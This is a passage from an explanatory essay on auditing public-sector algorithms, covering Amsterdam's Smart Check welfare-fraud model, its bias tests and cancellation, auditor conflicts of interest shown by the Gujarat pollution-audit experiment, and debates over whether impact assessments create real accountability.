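By the first three measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. By the last, it treated Dutch applicants worse, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Better engineering could not have removed this conflict entirely, because the measures are linked:

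false positive rate = share flagged × false discovery rate / share with nothing to investigate

The figures imply that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The false positive rate is the share of these applicants whom the model flagged. Even if the model had flagged both groups equally often, and the same share of its flags had been wrong in each group, the two false positive rates would have differed unless it never flagged anyone wrongly. All these figures also depend on investigators' judgements of who deserved a flag, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

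In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

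To correct the model, the developers changed the weight of past cases in its training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had deserved it, and did the reverse for applicants who had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

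In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications and found that the bias had reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. According to Lighthouse, it also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find a problem. The cut-off was probably too low, since more than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

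Some of the difference between women and men may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the women and 16.4 percent of the men. A gap of that size would appear about 6 times in 100 even if the model treated men and women identically. In its account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse. Lighthouse's version is easier to check because Lighthouse published the underlying counts, but the city supplied those counts and could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

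### Who could stop Smart Check

| Who received the plans or results | What they concluded | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte | Approved the project | Advise |
| The Participation Council, up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others | Stop (March 2022) | Advise |
| Hans de Zwart, an outside expert | Stop (November 2023) | Advise |
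| Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs | Stopped it (November 2023) | Decide |
| The elected city council | Agreed with the alderman (April 2024) | Question the alderman and vote |

The Participation Council objected more than a year before the pilot. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, but the city continued the project. It had been in development for years before the elected council learned of it, in the month the city had set for the pilot to begin. The city promised in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

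The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of going ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the team could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Groot Wassink refused, and later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

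Stopping was a reasonable decision, since the evidence of benefit was weak and the harm fell on people with little money. But the impact of stopping depends on what replaced the model. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The finding about the caseworkers had not led to a decision comparable to the vote on the algorithm.

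### When the client pays the auditor

Amsterdam paid Deloitte, which approved the project. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, although there is no evidence that the fee influenced Deloitte's view, and two public bodies the city consulted came to the same conclusion. An auditor whose client chooses and pays her may lose future work if she reports bad results, and other clients may avoid her too. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), warns that professional assessors are likely to depend financially on the companies they assess and on a reputation for being friendly to them.

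A third-party auditor may still have a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues recommend third-party assessment partly to reduce such conflicts. But their definition requires only that the assessors come from outside the team that builds and runs the system, so a consultant whom the vendor selects and pays would qualify.

The best evidence on the problem comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

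The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

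The researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at plants that had kept the ordinary system, to learn how honest its auditors were. For fine particles from boilers, the engineers found 59 percent of readings above the legal limit, while auditors had reported 7 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors.

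Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the estimate shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It often threatened to close plants or cut off their power when they exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely when they exceeded it slightly, so honest reports changed what plants did mainly where they risked these penalties.

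### What carries over to AI audits

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market. In all the markets they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. AI audits mostly work the same way. A city could copy the reform by having every buyer of a high-risk system pay into a fund, which would then assign auditors and pay a second team to repeat some of the auditors' work.

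The second team's job would be harder than in Gujarat. A pollution reading has a standard method and a legal limit, and the engineers could usually repeat it within a couple of weeks. A second auditor can likewise recalculate an impact ratio from the same files, but the two auditors may disagree about which groups to compare, as New York's did, or the vendor may have replaced the model in the meantime. They may also disagree about whether a six-week delay is a serious harm, and no measurement can settle that. In such cases, paying for accuracy could reward auditors for agreeing with the checkers.

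Penalties differ too. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants, while New York has barely enforced its hiring law. Without a credible penalty, more honest AI audits might change little. The experiment also tested all four changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment alone would work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues note that over a longer period, the checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

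The experiment also shows that independence and publication solve different problems. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish, and that was enough to reduce pollution. In the child-welfare case, a funder prompted a critical audit, but it had no visible effect because it stayed secret.

### Institutional change or paperwork

Selbst expects many companies to carry out compulsory assessments badly. The law has to rely on companies because they have the information, and it has to leave them some discretion because outsiders don't yet know which questions matter for each system. Companies then tend to interpret vague duties in ways that suit the business. He cites research on employment law that found employers set up diversity offices and training courses, and courts accepted these as signs of compliance even where the workplace remained unequal. America's environmental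 law also lost much of its force when the Supreme Court held that it was essentially about procedure.

Selbst still thinks assessments can be worthwhile, because they have two purposes. The first is to make developers consider harms early, though he argues in the published version of his article that this will work only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The second is to produce records that help the public understand these systems and help legislators write better rules later. The records can do this even if some companies comply poorly, because after enough good assessments of similar systems, another one adds little.

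The records may also gradually change the industry, because companies copy successful competitors and professionals carry their standards from job to job. Some companies already do more than the law requires, such as pulp mills that have spent heavily on reducing smells when no rule required it. Selbst admits that it is hard to tell how common this is, but he cites a trucking study in which large, well-known companies were more likely to exceed environmental rules. By the same logic, a famous AI developer may care more about a bad assessment than an obscure vendor of fraud scores does.

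Critics of this approach fear that assessments will instead make harmful systems look legitimate. Watkins and colleagues describe this as a worry about "the mere veneer of accountability", and cite research on how the World Bank used environmental assessments to make exploitative projects look green. They add that an "impact" in an assessment is only a stand-in for the harm people experience. The rent office might record a 40-day delay but not what the tenant went through while she waited.

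Smart Check gives both sides some support. De Zwart said the city had done "everything that the responsible-AI world recommends" and still continued with a fundamentally bad idea. The bias tests and approvals encouraged officials to try the model on real applicants, despite objections from the group representing those applicants. But the city's measurements also gave the alderman his reason to stop. Rotterdam told Lighthouse it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, so it had no such results to act on. The paperwork objection seems strongest against assessments with no measurement that could count against the system.

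Selbst's remedy is to put concrete minimum standards into the law. A rule that no more than 1 percent of honest rent applicants may wait over two weeks is much harder to reinterpret than a duty to consider delays. He accepts that companies may then aim for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent. A precise standard also needs someone independent to repeat the measurement, because reported readings may be adjusted to meet it. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, 73 percent of auditors' readings for boiler particles fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

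### How often findings change decisions

Recent evidence on what happens to findings consists largely of individual cases and assessors' own impressions. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that audits rarely achieve their implicit goal of holding organisations accountable. Drawing on earlier research, they attribute this partly to auditors focusing on a model's outputs without learning how the organisation around it works. They propose instead assessing a system throughout its development and recommending improvements along the way.

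Early assessment seems to make changes easier. Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, most of them before their designs were fixed. For a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, it recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before releasing them. Both changes are much easier to make at that stage than later. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the assessments helped teams take concrete action, but they don't count how many recommendations the teams adopted, and they are judging their own organisation's work.

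Counting the systems changed or cancelled after an assessment could understate or overstate the effect of assessments. A team that drops a project after a bad internal assessment may never announce it, and an organisation that cancels a system because of its cost or a newspaper story may credit the assessment afterwards. To measure the effect more reliably, a government with 60 systems awaiting assessment could assess a randomly chosen half in the first year, record every change and cancellation in both halves, and compare the two.
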